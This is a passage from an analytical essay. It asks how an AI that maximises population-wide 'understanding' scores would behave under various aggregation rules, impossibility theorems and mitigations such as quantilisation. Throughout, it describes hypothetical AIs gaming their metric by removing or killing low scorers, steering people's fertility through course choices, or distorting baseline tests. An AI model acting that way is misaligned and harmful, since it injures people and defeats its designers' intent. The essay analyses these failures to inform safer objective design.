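In each pair, the better group has the higher total and average. Once the groups are combined, the averages reverse, so the rule no longer ranks them. This is milder than under the average rule, where the combined result would count as a loss.

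Some economists and philosophers accept that many populations can't be ranked. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, examine which incomplete rankings are compatible with a standard theory of choice under risk. Accepting incomplete rankings may be right for a philosopher, who can leave a question open, but it is less useful for an AI that has to decide today whether to fund the schools.

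### Counting each extra person for less

The second mixture ranks every pair of groups, but counts each extra person for less than the one before. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, recounts the philosopher Thomas Hurka's argument for this. People do much more to save the last few members of an endangered species than to save a few members of a species with millions. Similarly, understanding seems to matter less in the billionth copy of a digital Ana than in the first.

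The economist Yew-Kwang Ng described a rule of this kind in 1989, without endorsing it. It multiplies the average by a function of the number of people, N, that rises more and more slowly:

value = A × f(N), where f(N) = 1 + α + α² + … + α^(N−1).

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.99, f(3) is 2.97, so three people count as almost three. But f(100) is only 63.4, and f never exceeds 100 however many people there are.

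In a small population, an AI following this rule behaves sensibly. The rule gives the group of Ana, Ben and Chi a value of 108.9, which would fall to 99.5 without Chi. Teaching Ana for ten hours would raise it to 148.5, while adding forty newcomers who each score 1 would raise it only to 122.4. The total rule ranked teaching Ana and adding the newcomers equally.

As the population grows, the AI becomes harder to please. Adding someone who scores u to n people who average A (with A positive) raises the value only if

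u > A × [1 − (n + 1)αⁿ / f(n + 1)].

The right-hand side works like a zero level that rises with the population. With α at 0.99 and an average of 50, it takes these values:

| People already there | Score a newcomer must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 21.0 |
| 1,000 | 49.98 |

The same cut-off applies to removing people, where A is the average of everyone else. In a group of four, the AI would protect almost anyone who understood anything. In a town of 1,001, it would gain from removing nearly everyone below the average. Designers who tested the AI on a few families would see it follow something close to the total rule, and would learn very little about how it would treat a country.

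The rule can also rank adding misinformed people above adding slightly informed ones, a problem Dunn borrows from Gustaf Arrhenius's work on welfare. Suppose the AI must choose between adding ten people who score −10 and adding a hundred who score 1.

| | Starting with 3 people at 50 | Starting with 1,000 people at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Add nobody | 148.5 | 5,000 |
| Add ten people at −10 | 47.1 | 4,940 |
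| Add a hundred people at 1 | 156.5 | 4,554 |

In the large population, extra people hardly change f, so only the average matters, and a hundred people at 1 lower it more than ten people at −10. An AI forced to add one group or the other would choose the ten, whose beliefs are mostly false. The problem also arises without negative scores, because the AI would choose ten people at 0.1 over a hundred at 5.

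Dunn's No Simpson counterexample sets α at 0.9. A hundred people who score 3 have a value of 29.999, and fifty people who score 3.01 have a value of 29.945. Doubling both groups puts the second ahead, by 30.099 to 30.000. Dunn says this also violates a weaker version of the principle, which only covers comparisons between groups of equal size. That seems to be a mistake, because the example compares a hundred people with fifty. f(N) is the same for groups of equal size, so Ng's rule ranks them by their totals and can't violate the weaker version.

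### Discounting people by rank

Sider's own rule, which he calls geometrism, discounts people individually. It lists everyone with a score of zero or more from highest to lowest, and multiplies the first score by 1, the second by r, the third by r² and so on, where r is slightly below 1. People with negative scores go on a separate list, with the lowest score first:

value = (u₁ + r·u₂ + r²·u₃ + …) + (v₁ + r·v₂ + r²·v₃ + …).

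(Sider divides by a number slightly above 1, which comes to the same thing.)

Under this rule, removing someone with a positive score is never an improvement. When such a person joins the list, everyone above them keeps the same weight. Each place from theirs down now holds a score at least as high as before, and the list gains one more place at the end, so the value always rises. With r at 0.99, removing Chi would lower the value from 109.4 to 99.6.

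Chi would still gain little. Among three people, an hour with Ana adds 4 points and an hour with Chi adds 0.98, so the rule behaves like the total. In a country of a million people, it gives almost all the weight to people at the top of the list. A point for the 500th person counts for less than a hundredth of a point for the first. Once a thousand people understood everything, the AI would have almost no reason to teach anyone else, because complete understanding for the other 999,000 could add at most 0.4 points to a value of nearly 10,000.

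The separate list for negative scores brings another danger. A thousand people at −50 lower the value by almost 5,000, but any number of further people at −50 would lower it by only another 0.2. So if a thousand people were already badly deluded, the AI could delude everyone who ranked low on the positive list and barely lower the value.

Sider doesn't recommend the rule, partly because of its extreme results for distributive justice. He also notes that the weights depend on people who have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose Ana at 60 and Chi at 10 are the only people. Chi has better lessons and would gain 7 points an hour, while Ana would gain 4, so the AI teaches Chi. If the list also includes two hundred ancient Egyptians who scored between 10 and 60, Chi's 7 points count for only 0.9, and the AI teaches Ana.

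Dunn's objection is again about No Simpson. In one group, all 100 people score 9. In the other, one person scores 10, fifty score 9 and forty-nine score 1. Dunn sets r at 0.99 and reports that the equal group ranks higher at first, but lower when both groups double in size. In fact, one doubling doesn't reverse the ranking, but repeated doubling eventually does.

| People in each group | Value if all score 9 | Value of the unequal group |
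|---|---|---|
| 100 | 571 | 385 |
| 200 | 779 | 602 |
| 800 | 900 | 894 |
| 1,600 | 900 | 915 |

The ranking reverses between 800 and 1,600 people. Each larger group is two copies of a smaller one, so the rule violates No Simpson. It also violates the weaker version, because the groups being compared are the same size. With r at 0.95, the ranking of Dunn's original groups reverses after one doubling, as their values go from 178.9 and 169.2 to 180.0 and 181.1.

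The last row of the table is a problem even for someone who doesn't care about No Simpson. Moving from the equal group to the unequal one takes 8 points from each of 784 people and gives 1 point to each of 16 others. The total falls from 14,400 to 8,144, and the AI counts this as progress. Someone can object to this without thinking that unequal understanding is bad in itself.

### How slowly the discount should set in

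Bringing α or r closer to 1 would let people keep nearly their full weight until the population is enormous. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, argue that this repair removes the reason for having a discount. They test two rules for welfare, one from Ng's family and one that discounts by rank from the bottom, so that the worst-off person gets the most weight. They leave out Sider's rule, partly because of what it implies about inequality.

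In their test case, about 120 billion past people have an average welfare of 1, a billion people have a welfare of 2, which is excellent by present standards, and a trillion future people have a welfare of 10. Spears and Stefánsson ask whether adding one more life at 2, such as a happy professor's, would make the world worse. They expect most readers to say no, even though that life would lower the average.

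For the rule in Ng's family, Spears and Stefánsson use f(N) = 1 − e^(−N/K), where a larger K means a slower discount. For the rule to accept the professor, K must be at least 2.35 trillion people. (An α of 0.99 in Ng's own formula corresponds to a K of about 100.) They compare ten billion people with very good lives to a crowd whose members each have 1 percent as much welfare. The total rule ranks the crowd higher once it exceeds a trillion people. The calibrated rule does so at 1.30 trillion, and the rule that discounts from the bottom at 1.13 trillion. So a rule that accepts the professor still ranks the crowd higher in many cases, although it never ranks a crowd above *every* group of well-off people.

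Spears and Stefánsson call these results suggestive and note that an upper limit on how much any one life can count would avoid them. For welfare, such a limit means that some very large benefits to people who are already well off add nothing. A score for understanding that runs from 0 to 100 already has a limit, which weakens their argument considerably. Suppose a trillion people average 100 and the newcomer scores 50. Accepting the newcomer then requires a K of only about 800 billion, and at that level ten billion people who understand everything outrank any number who score 1. But a billion people who understand everything would still rank below 107 billion who score 1, compared with just over 100 billion under the total rule. For groups much smaller than the population of a vast future, the calibrated rule gives almost the same rankings as the total rule.

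### Two impossibility theorems

After so many failed compromises, one might suspect that the search is hopeless. Dunn proves two theorems to that effect. The first says that no rule can satisfy all four of these principles:

- **Nominal-Notable.** For any one person, some larger group whose members each score very slightly less is better.
- **Transitivity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.
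- **No Repugnance.** A group whose members all have very high scores is never worse than a larger group whose members all have very low positive scores.
- **No Simpson.**

To make the proof concrete, suppose that a drop of one point is very slight and that two people are always enough to make up for it.

1. By Nominal-Notable, two people who score 99 are better than one who scores 100.
2. Take three people who score 100, and match each of them with a different pair at 99. Each pair is better than the person it is matched with, so by No Simpson all six people at 99 are together better than the three at 100.
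3. By Nominal-Notable again, two people at 98 are better than one at 99. Matching each of the six with a pair, No Simpson makes twelve people at 98 better than six at 99.
4. By Transitivity, twelve people at 98 are better than three at 100.
5. Repeating this lowers everyone's score by a point and doubles the group each time. After 95 rounds, about 10²⁹ people who score 5 are better than three who score 100.
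6. No Repugnance says that the three are not worse than any such crowd, which is a contradiction.

If it took ten people or a thousand to make up for a lost point, the crowd would have to be even larger, but the contradiction would remain.

The proof assumes that a finite number of very slight losses can lead from a very high score to a very low one. Arrhenius's better-known theorems about welfare rest on a similar assumption, Finite Fine-Grainedness, which *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of finite fine-grainedness)* calls dubious. Without it, a rule could rank some levels of welfare above any quantity of lower ones. The paper also has an impossibility result for risky options that doesn't need the assumption. Rejecting the assumption looks less promising for understanding, because people can forget what they know one small fact at a time.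 Somebody would have to say which of those facts marks the border between higher and lower levels, and an AI would then sacrifice almost anything to get people across it.

Dunn's second theorem replaces Nominal-Notable with two other principles. Under Partial Additivity, if two groups are equally large, the one with the higher total is better. Under Partial Dominance, a group is better than another if it is at least as large and each of its members outscores everyone in the other. According to the theorem, no rule satisfies both principles along with Transitivity, No Simpson and No Repugnance.

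The proof starts with some experts and an equal number of deluded people. In the first step, the experts become slightly better informed, and a larger number of slightly less deluded people replace the deluded ones. This is an improvement by Partial Dominance and No Simpson. The second step replaces this whole population with the original deluded people and a huge crowd of barely informed ones, which is a further improvement by Partial Additivity. Together, the two steps replace the experts with the crowd, which violates No Repugnance.

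This theorem is much less convincing, because its first step treats a thousand people at −49 as better than two people at −50. Dunn elsewhere criticises the average rule for the same kind of verdict. The total rule rejects this verdict, since −49,000 is less than −100, so it violates Partial Dominance as well as No Repugnance, although Dunn mentions only No Repugnance. Limiting Partial Dominance to positive scores would make it plausible, but the proof would then fail. Nobody seems to have published this or any other objection to the theorem, and Dunn's (2025) list of publications includes no sequel.

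### What each rule gives up

The first theorem doesn't have this flaw, so every rule violates at least one of the theorem's four principles. All the rules below satisfy Transitivity.

| Rule | What it gives up | What an optimiser gains from as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Total, with zero at the bottom of the scale | No Repugnance | Creating crowds of people who understand almost nothing |
| Total, with a higher zero level | Nominal-Notable, for scores at or below that level | Removing people who score below it |
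| Average | Nominal-Notable and No Simpson | Removing people who score below the average |
| Two-dimensional | Nominal-Notable and No Simpson | Replacing slow learners, and doing as it likes when total and average disagree |
| Ng's | No Simpson | Removing people below the average once the population is large |
| Sider's | No Simpson | Neglecting everyone but the top few hundred once the population is large |

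With α or r at 0.99, the last two rules also violate No Repugnance for small groups. Under Ng's rule, for example, 459 people who score 3 outrank three people who understand everything.

Dunn gives up No Repugnance and accepts the epistemic repugnant conclusion. Giving up No Simpson instead creates a problem for an AI. Under Ng's rule or Sider's, what Chi is worth depends on how many other people there are, so the AI could treat Chi well in a village and badly in a country without any change in its goal or in Chi. A philosopher who only wants to compare groups may still find No Simpson the easier principle to give up, since few people have firm intuitions about merging school districts.

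## Deciding in advance who counts

Under most of the rules so far, the AI can improve its score by changing who is counted. If designers can't find a formula that avoids this, they could decide who counts before the AI starts, or make the AI optimise less hard. These remedies remove some incentives, but most also create new ones.

### A list of everyone alive at the start

The simplest remedy is to list everyone alive on the day the AI starts and count only their understanding. Nobody joins the list later, so forty newcomers who each score 1 would add nothing, and the AI has no reason to create them. As long as nobody leaves the list either, the total and average rules again rank all plans in the same order.

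Others have recommended a fixed list of who counts, or at least warned about not having one. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about combining people's preferences into a goal for an AI, warns that a changing population gives people, and possibly the AI, reasons to create, destroy and modify others to shift the result in their favor.

But a fixed list leaves out everyone born later. Dev, the newcomer who gains 6 points an hour, learns faster than Ana. If Dev was born after the list closed, ten hours with Dev would earn the AI nothing, while ten hours with Ana would earn it 40 points. Twelve years after the start, no primary-school pupil would be on the list. An AI that ran the schools would teach those children only if it expected to need them, for example as doctors for the people who count. It might also discourage births, because parents of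 small children have less time to study.

The designers could add the newborns every year, but the AI would have a reason to stop them. Once Dev joined the list, he would get hours that would otherwise go to Ana, a loss of 40 points by the AI's current list. The designers could avoid this by writing the yearly additions into the goal from the start. The AI would then accept them, but it could again change its score by influencing who is born.

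### How to score the dead

Everyone on the list will eventually die, so the designers have to decide how to score someone who has died. Suppose the AI has already spent 10 hours on Ana, so the three people now score 100, 40 and 10, an average of 50.

| Score of a dead person | Average if Ana dies | Average if Chi dies |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the dead leave the list | 25 | 70 |
| Zero | 16.7 | 46.7 |
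| Their last score while alive | 50 | 50 |

If people leave the list when they die, the AI again has a reason to remove Chi. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) discusses a similar problem for AIs that follow the combined values of society. If every living adult has a say and nobody else does, killing someone is neutral by that standard, because the victim no longer has a say. Baum adds that the killing can still be wrong under the law or another ethical theory, but an AI with only one goal would have no other theory to consult.

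Scoring the dead at zero gives the AI a reason to keep everyone alive, as Heitzig and Potham's power objective does if the dead stay in its sum. But the protection is unequal, since Ana's death would lower the total ten times as much as Chi's, and it is excessive. Once the people on the list had learned all they could, the AI could raise the total only by prolonging their lives, so it would have reason to stop Ana from climbing mountains and to keep Ben on a ventilator against his wishes. If somebody's score were −50, however, their death would raise the total by 50 points. Under the minimum rule, if nobody's score is negative, the first death fixes the minimum at 0 permanently, and the AI would then have no reason to teach anyone.

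If the AI keeps counting people at their last score after they die, it no longer has a reason to prolong life regardless of the consequences, but it also has no reason to keep a fully taught person alive. Ana can't rise above 100, she uses food and electricity that could support Ben's lessons, and she will probably forget things as she ages. If dementia would take her from 100 to 5, the AI could keep the total 95 points higher by making sure she died first. It would also have no reason to keep Chi alive if no lesson could teach Chi anything more.

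One compromise would be to keep a dead person's last score if the AI couldn't have prevented the death, and otherwise to set it to zero. This would penalize killing without making immortality the goal. But somebody would have to judge whether the AI could have prevented each death, and the AI would have a reason to stay out of medicine, so that it couldn't have prevented the deaths of people it had finished teaching.

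### Snapshots and lifetimes

The table describes a single moment, so the designers would have to choose which moment counts. If the AI's success depended only on what people understood on 1 January 2060, it would teach them as much as it could just before that date and have no reason to stop them forgetting it all by February. If the dead scored zero and the date were 150 years away, every plan would score zero unless the AI found a way to stop ageing, so it would put all its effort into that search and postpone teaching.

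Adding up scores over time avoids the arbitrary date. If Ana stays at 100 for 40 years, she contributes 4,000 point-years. The AI would then prefer to teach young people, because a lasting one-point gain adds 60 point-years for a 20-year-old and only 10 for a 70-year-old if both live to 80. Many people would accept that, but fewer would accept that in hospitals, one more year of Ana's life would be worth as much as ten more years of Chi's.

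Scoring people by their average level over their lives removes the reward for longevity, but penalises decline. If we ignore childhood, somebody who spends 70 years at level 60 and then 10 years with dementia at level 5 averages 53.1. Dying at 70 would have kept their average at 60. The designers could instead score people by the highest level they reach, which decline can't lower. But then the AI would have no reason to treat dementia, or to do anything else for people past their peak.

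### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Some philosophers defend views that resemble a fixed list. They call these views person-affecting, and the idea behind them is that it is good to make people happy but neutral to make happy people. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, describe two versions. If we replace well-being with understanding, their value functions are:

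Presentism: the sum of uᵢ over everyone who exists now or existed in the past.

Necessitarianism: the sum of uᵢ over everyone who will exist whichever option the agent chooses.

Unlike a fixed list, presentism changes who counts as time passes. In January the AI would plan to give Ana all its hours for the next ten years. If Dev is born in June, the AI will want to switch to Dev. An AI that foresees this has a reason in January to commit itself irrevocably to Ana, since Dev doesn't count yet.

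Necessitarianism does better with children whose births the AI can't affect, because it counts them before they exist. But the designers need to be careful about what "exist" means. Chi has already lived, so in one sense Chi exists whatever the AI does. If the designers instead ask whether Chi will exist at some future date whatever the AI does, Chi counts only if none of the AI's options would kill Chi before then. An AI that could kill anyone it chose would then count nobody and have no reason to teach anyone.

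A more familiar objection, Parfit's non-identity problem, is that most large policies change who is born. Suppose an AI must choose between two education programmes.

| | Average of people alive now | Average of people born in 50 years' time |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 50 | 70 |
| Programme B | 51 | 20 |

The programmes send people to different colleges and different jobs, so they meet different partners and have children at different times. After 50 years there may be no child who would have been born under both programmes. If so, that whole generation doesn't count under necessitarianism, and Programme B is preferred because of a one-point difference. The children who score 20 can't complain that Programme B harmed them either, because they would never have existed under Programme A.

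One could match children by order of birth, so that the thousandth child under one programme corresponds to the thousandth under the other. This makes Programme A better again. But it only works when both programmes lead to the same number of births. Otherwise the designers need a rule for the extra children, which is the problem they were trying to avoid. Philosophers still debate person-affecting views. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), Melinda Roberts defends one against two objections about probability. But for an AI that will influence schools for generations, ignoring almost everyone born later seems too serious a drawback.

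### Rewarding gains over a starting point

Giving the AI credit only for what people learn, and not for what they already understood, doesn't change which plan is best under the total rule if the population is fixed. Ana, Ben and Chi start with 110 points between them, so this subtracts 110 from every plan's total, and Ana still gets all 10 hours.

Average gain works differently when people can leave. If Ana gains 40 points and the others gain none, the average gain is 13.3, or 20 if Chi leaves. The next year, Ana is at 100 and can't gain anything. Ten hours with Ben would add 20 points, for an average gain of 6.7 across all three, or 10 if Ana leaves. The AI would now benefit from getting rid of the person who understands most, and would benefit even more if it could replace her with a beginner.

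England's Progress 8 is a measure of this kind, but schools' scores have depended on which pupils they admit and keep. The measure adjusts for where pupils start but not for everything else that affects how much they will learn, so a school can still raise its score by losing pupils it expects to make little progress.

One useful safeguard in Progress 8 is that the starting scores come from tests pupils take before secondary school, so a secondary school can't easily lower them. A tutor that sets its own starting test could lower the scores by making the test confusing or by delaying lessons until after it. An AI that taught people from early childhood would have many opportunities to do this, because no school would have taught them first.

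How the designers treat losses also matters. If they add up each year's change and count losses in full, the total is the final score minus the first. If they count only gains, the AI can earn 20 points every time Ana forgets 20 points' worth of physics and learns it again.

### Drifting towards the total rule

The designers might admit that they don't know which rule is right and give the AI some credence in several. Greaves and Ord study the natural way to act on such a mixture, maximising expected moral value. To compare two options, the agent takes the difference in their value under each rule, multiplies it by its credence in that rule, and adds up the results.

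Suppose the AI has credence p in the total rule and 1 − p in the average rule. There are n people who average 50, and it can add someone who will score 30. The total rises by 30 and the average falls by 20/(n + 1), so the expected gain is

30p − 20(1 − p)/(n + 1).

If p is 1 percent, this is positive whenever there are more than 65 people to begin with. If p is one in a million, it becomes positive at about 670,000 people. The AI can be almost certain that adding the newcomer makes things worse and still do it, because in a large population the newcomer causes only a tiny loss under the average rule but still a gain of 30 under the total rule.

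Greaves and Ord prove that this happens for any credence above zero in the total view. The rivals they consider include the average view, presentism, necessitarianism and rules like Ng's, and their result also holds for Sider's rule. Under all of these, any loss from adding the extra person shrinks toward zero as the population grows. The mixture therefore behaves in the opposite way to Ng's rule, which resembles the total view in a small population and the average view in a large one.

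Adding points of total understanding to points of average understanding may seem arbitrary, because they are different units. Designers could choose the scale so that a lesson for somebody alive today counts equally under both rules, which means multiplying the average by the present population, N. At a credence of 1 percent in the total rule, the AI would then refuse to add one newcomer who scores 30, or a thousand such newcomers in a large country. But the loss under the average rule can never exceed 20N, however many people the AI adds, whereas the gain under the total rule has no limit. The AI would therefore create the newcomers if it could make more than 65 for every person already alive. A different fixed scale can raise the number of newcomers at which the total rule determines the decision, but there is always such a number.

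Greaves and Ord think this could matter in practice. They imagine that humanity could settle 100,000 planets for an average of 200,000 years each if people alive at the time gave up a tenth of their quality of life for a century. The total view favours settlement about 100 million times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, so a credence in the total view of just over one in 100 million would be enough to favour settlement overall. Those numbers assume that both views value a benefit to an existing person equally. If one instead scales the views to give them equal influence, the result becomes harder to obtain and depends on the details.

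Strictly speaking, the total rule wins only if the AI gives no credence to rules with a different zero level. Suppose it has 40 percent credence in a total with the zero level at 0 and 10 percent in one with the zero level at 50. Together these are equivalent to 50 percent credence in a single rule with the zero level at 10, the weighted average of the two. Chi scores 10, so under this combined rule Chi's existence makes no difference. If the AI had more credence in high zero levels, the combined rule would count a large population as a disaster, and that verdict would outweigh the other rules in the same way.

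Greaves and Ord think it is reasonable to take all this as a reason to reject expected moral value, but they point out that anyone who does so needs another way to decide. Following the rule with the highest credence isn't obviously better, because if that credence is only 10 percent, the agent may choose something it is 90 percent sure is much worse.

They also argue that an honest enquirer should probably give the total and critical-level views a credence of at least 1 percent. An AI's designers have more freedom because they are choosing a goal, not reporting a belief. They could leave both views out, but the AI would then no longer represent the designers' uncertainty.

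### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, treats the impossibility theorems as a reason not to give an AI a single utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. The AI's objective could instead leave some comparisons open, or assign probabilities to several complete rankings of outcomes.

Dunn's first theorem shows how much uncertainty this requires. In the example, 95 apparent improvements led from three people who understand everything to a crowd who score 5, but under No Repugnance that crowd can't be better. These 96 comparisons can't all be right. If an AI were certain of all 95 steps, it would have to conclude that the crowd is better, so it can't leave only the last comparison open. To avoid contradicting any of the comparisons outright, it must be unsure of at least two.

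Every complete ranking gets at least one of the 96 comparisons wrong. If an AI assigns probabilities to rankings, the comparisons' chances of error must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one comparison has a chance of error of 1/96 or more. That is only about 1 percent, which suggests that an AI could respect all of these intuitions fairly well at once. With a cycle of only three comparisons, at least one would have a chance of error of at least a third.

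It is less clear what the AI should do when it is torn. Eckersley suggests it might ask humans, do nothing or choose at random. Doing nothing isn't neutral for an AI that already runs a country's schools, because children are born and teachers retire while it waits. Choosing at random is risky when there are many decisions. If the AI picked a ranking each time in proportion to the ranking's probability, it would follow a ranking with a 1 percent probability in about ten of every thousand choices, and one of those ten might be whether to let Chi die. Asking humans seems best, provided the AI has no stake in their answer.

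### Optimising less hard

Designers could also keep an imperfect rule but stop the AI from pursuing it to the limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes several ways to do this, including limiting how strongly an AI optimises and how far ahead it plans. Weaker optimisation is meant to help because an AI usually has to search harder to find a way to cheat than to find the behaviour its designers wanted.

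This is plausible for obscure software exploits but much less so for an average, because anyone can see that removing the lowest score raises it. School staff in Florida and England have already worked that out.

Heitzig and Potham's method, which makes the AI choose higher-scoring actions more often, doesn't help much here. It makes an action's probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score and β sets how strongly the AI optimises. Suppose the AI scores actions by average understanding and has only two options. It can teach Ana and keep Chi, for an average of 50, or teach Ana and remove Chi, for an average of 70. The AI removes Chi 80 percent of the time with β at 0.1, and 53 percent of the time with β at 0.01. However weakly it optimises, it is never less likely to remove Chi than to keep Chi.

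Quantilisation gives a better guarantee. The designers start from a distribution of plans they trust, such as those human educators might propose. The AI picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of those plans, in proportion to how likely the educators were to propose each one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition in which, ignoring ties, a plan with original probability P has a probability of P/q if it is in that fraction and zero otherwise. If q is 1 percent, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was among the educators. If one educator in a million would propose killing somebody, the AI would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan.

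*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human educators are a doubtful source, given the evidence from schools. Quantilisation protects people from what humans would hardly ever do, but it can lead an AI to always commit an abuse that is fairly common among humans. If one educator in a hundred would quietly move the weakest pupils elsewhere, and those plans produced the highest averages, the entire top 1 percent would consist of such plans, and every plan the AI chose would push pupils out.

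A short planning horizon works better against some incentives than others. Under the total rule, a newborn adds nothing at first and takes years to teach, so an AI that looks only a month ahead has no reason to encourage births. Under the average rule, a newborn lowers the score and removing Chi raises it, both immediately, so the same AI would see only the advantages of a smaller population. A short horizon would also hurt people who learn slowly at first and faster later.

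Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure as a constraint on an AI that pursues some other goal. For example, the AI might have to keep the measure from falling below its starting level. Applied to understanding, this would remove the AI's reason to keep raising the score. But they warn that such a constraint can be impossible to satisfy. If it applied to average understanding, a single birth would breach it.

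### Leaving population decisions to humans

The most attractive remedy may be to forbid the AI from deciding on births, deaths and migration. It would teach whoever was there, and people would decide for themselves whether to have children. The ban would rule out the worst actions, but the AI could still influence the people who make these decisions.

Teaching probably affects how many children people have. In the same Institute for Futures Studies volume as Roberts's paper, Lawson and Spears examine how the education of potential parents interacts with fertility and what this means for social policy. An AI tutor could exploit this connection without lying, and an observer would see only a sensible course recommendation. Suppose the AI can offer a young couple a course on astronomy or one on how children affect household finances. Both would add 10 points to each of their scores, but the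 AI expects the finance course to put them off having a baby. It will recommend finance if it follows the average rule and astronomy if it follows the total rule.

Putting population policy to a vote has the same weakness, since the AI would be educating the voters. Heitzig and Potham expect that even their power-sharing AI might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another, if that helped them attain more goals. Baum adds that a society can't vote on who should have a say without first deciding whose votes count, so the designers have to make that choice themselves. Future children won't be able to vote in any case.

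Designers could remove the incentive as well as the opportunity by changing how the AI evaluates its plans. The AI would evaluate every plan using the same forecast of births and deaths, which assumes that it does nothing. Persuading a couple not to have a baby would then leave its score unchanged, because the forecast would still include the baby. The AI would also gain nothing by killing Chi, because the calculation would still treat Chi as alive. It would still have a reason to teach the children in the forecast once they were born.

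The drawback is that the AI would become indifferent to its effects on the population. If one of its plans happened to halve the birth rate or send people on dangerous expeditions, nothing in its goal would count against the plan. Humans would have to notice and stop such effects, and they might need the AI's help. The AI's goal would give it no reason either to mislead them about births or to warn them.
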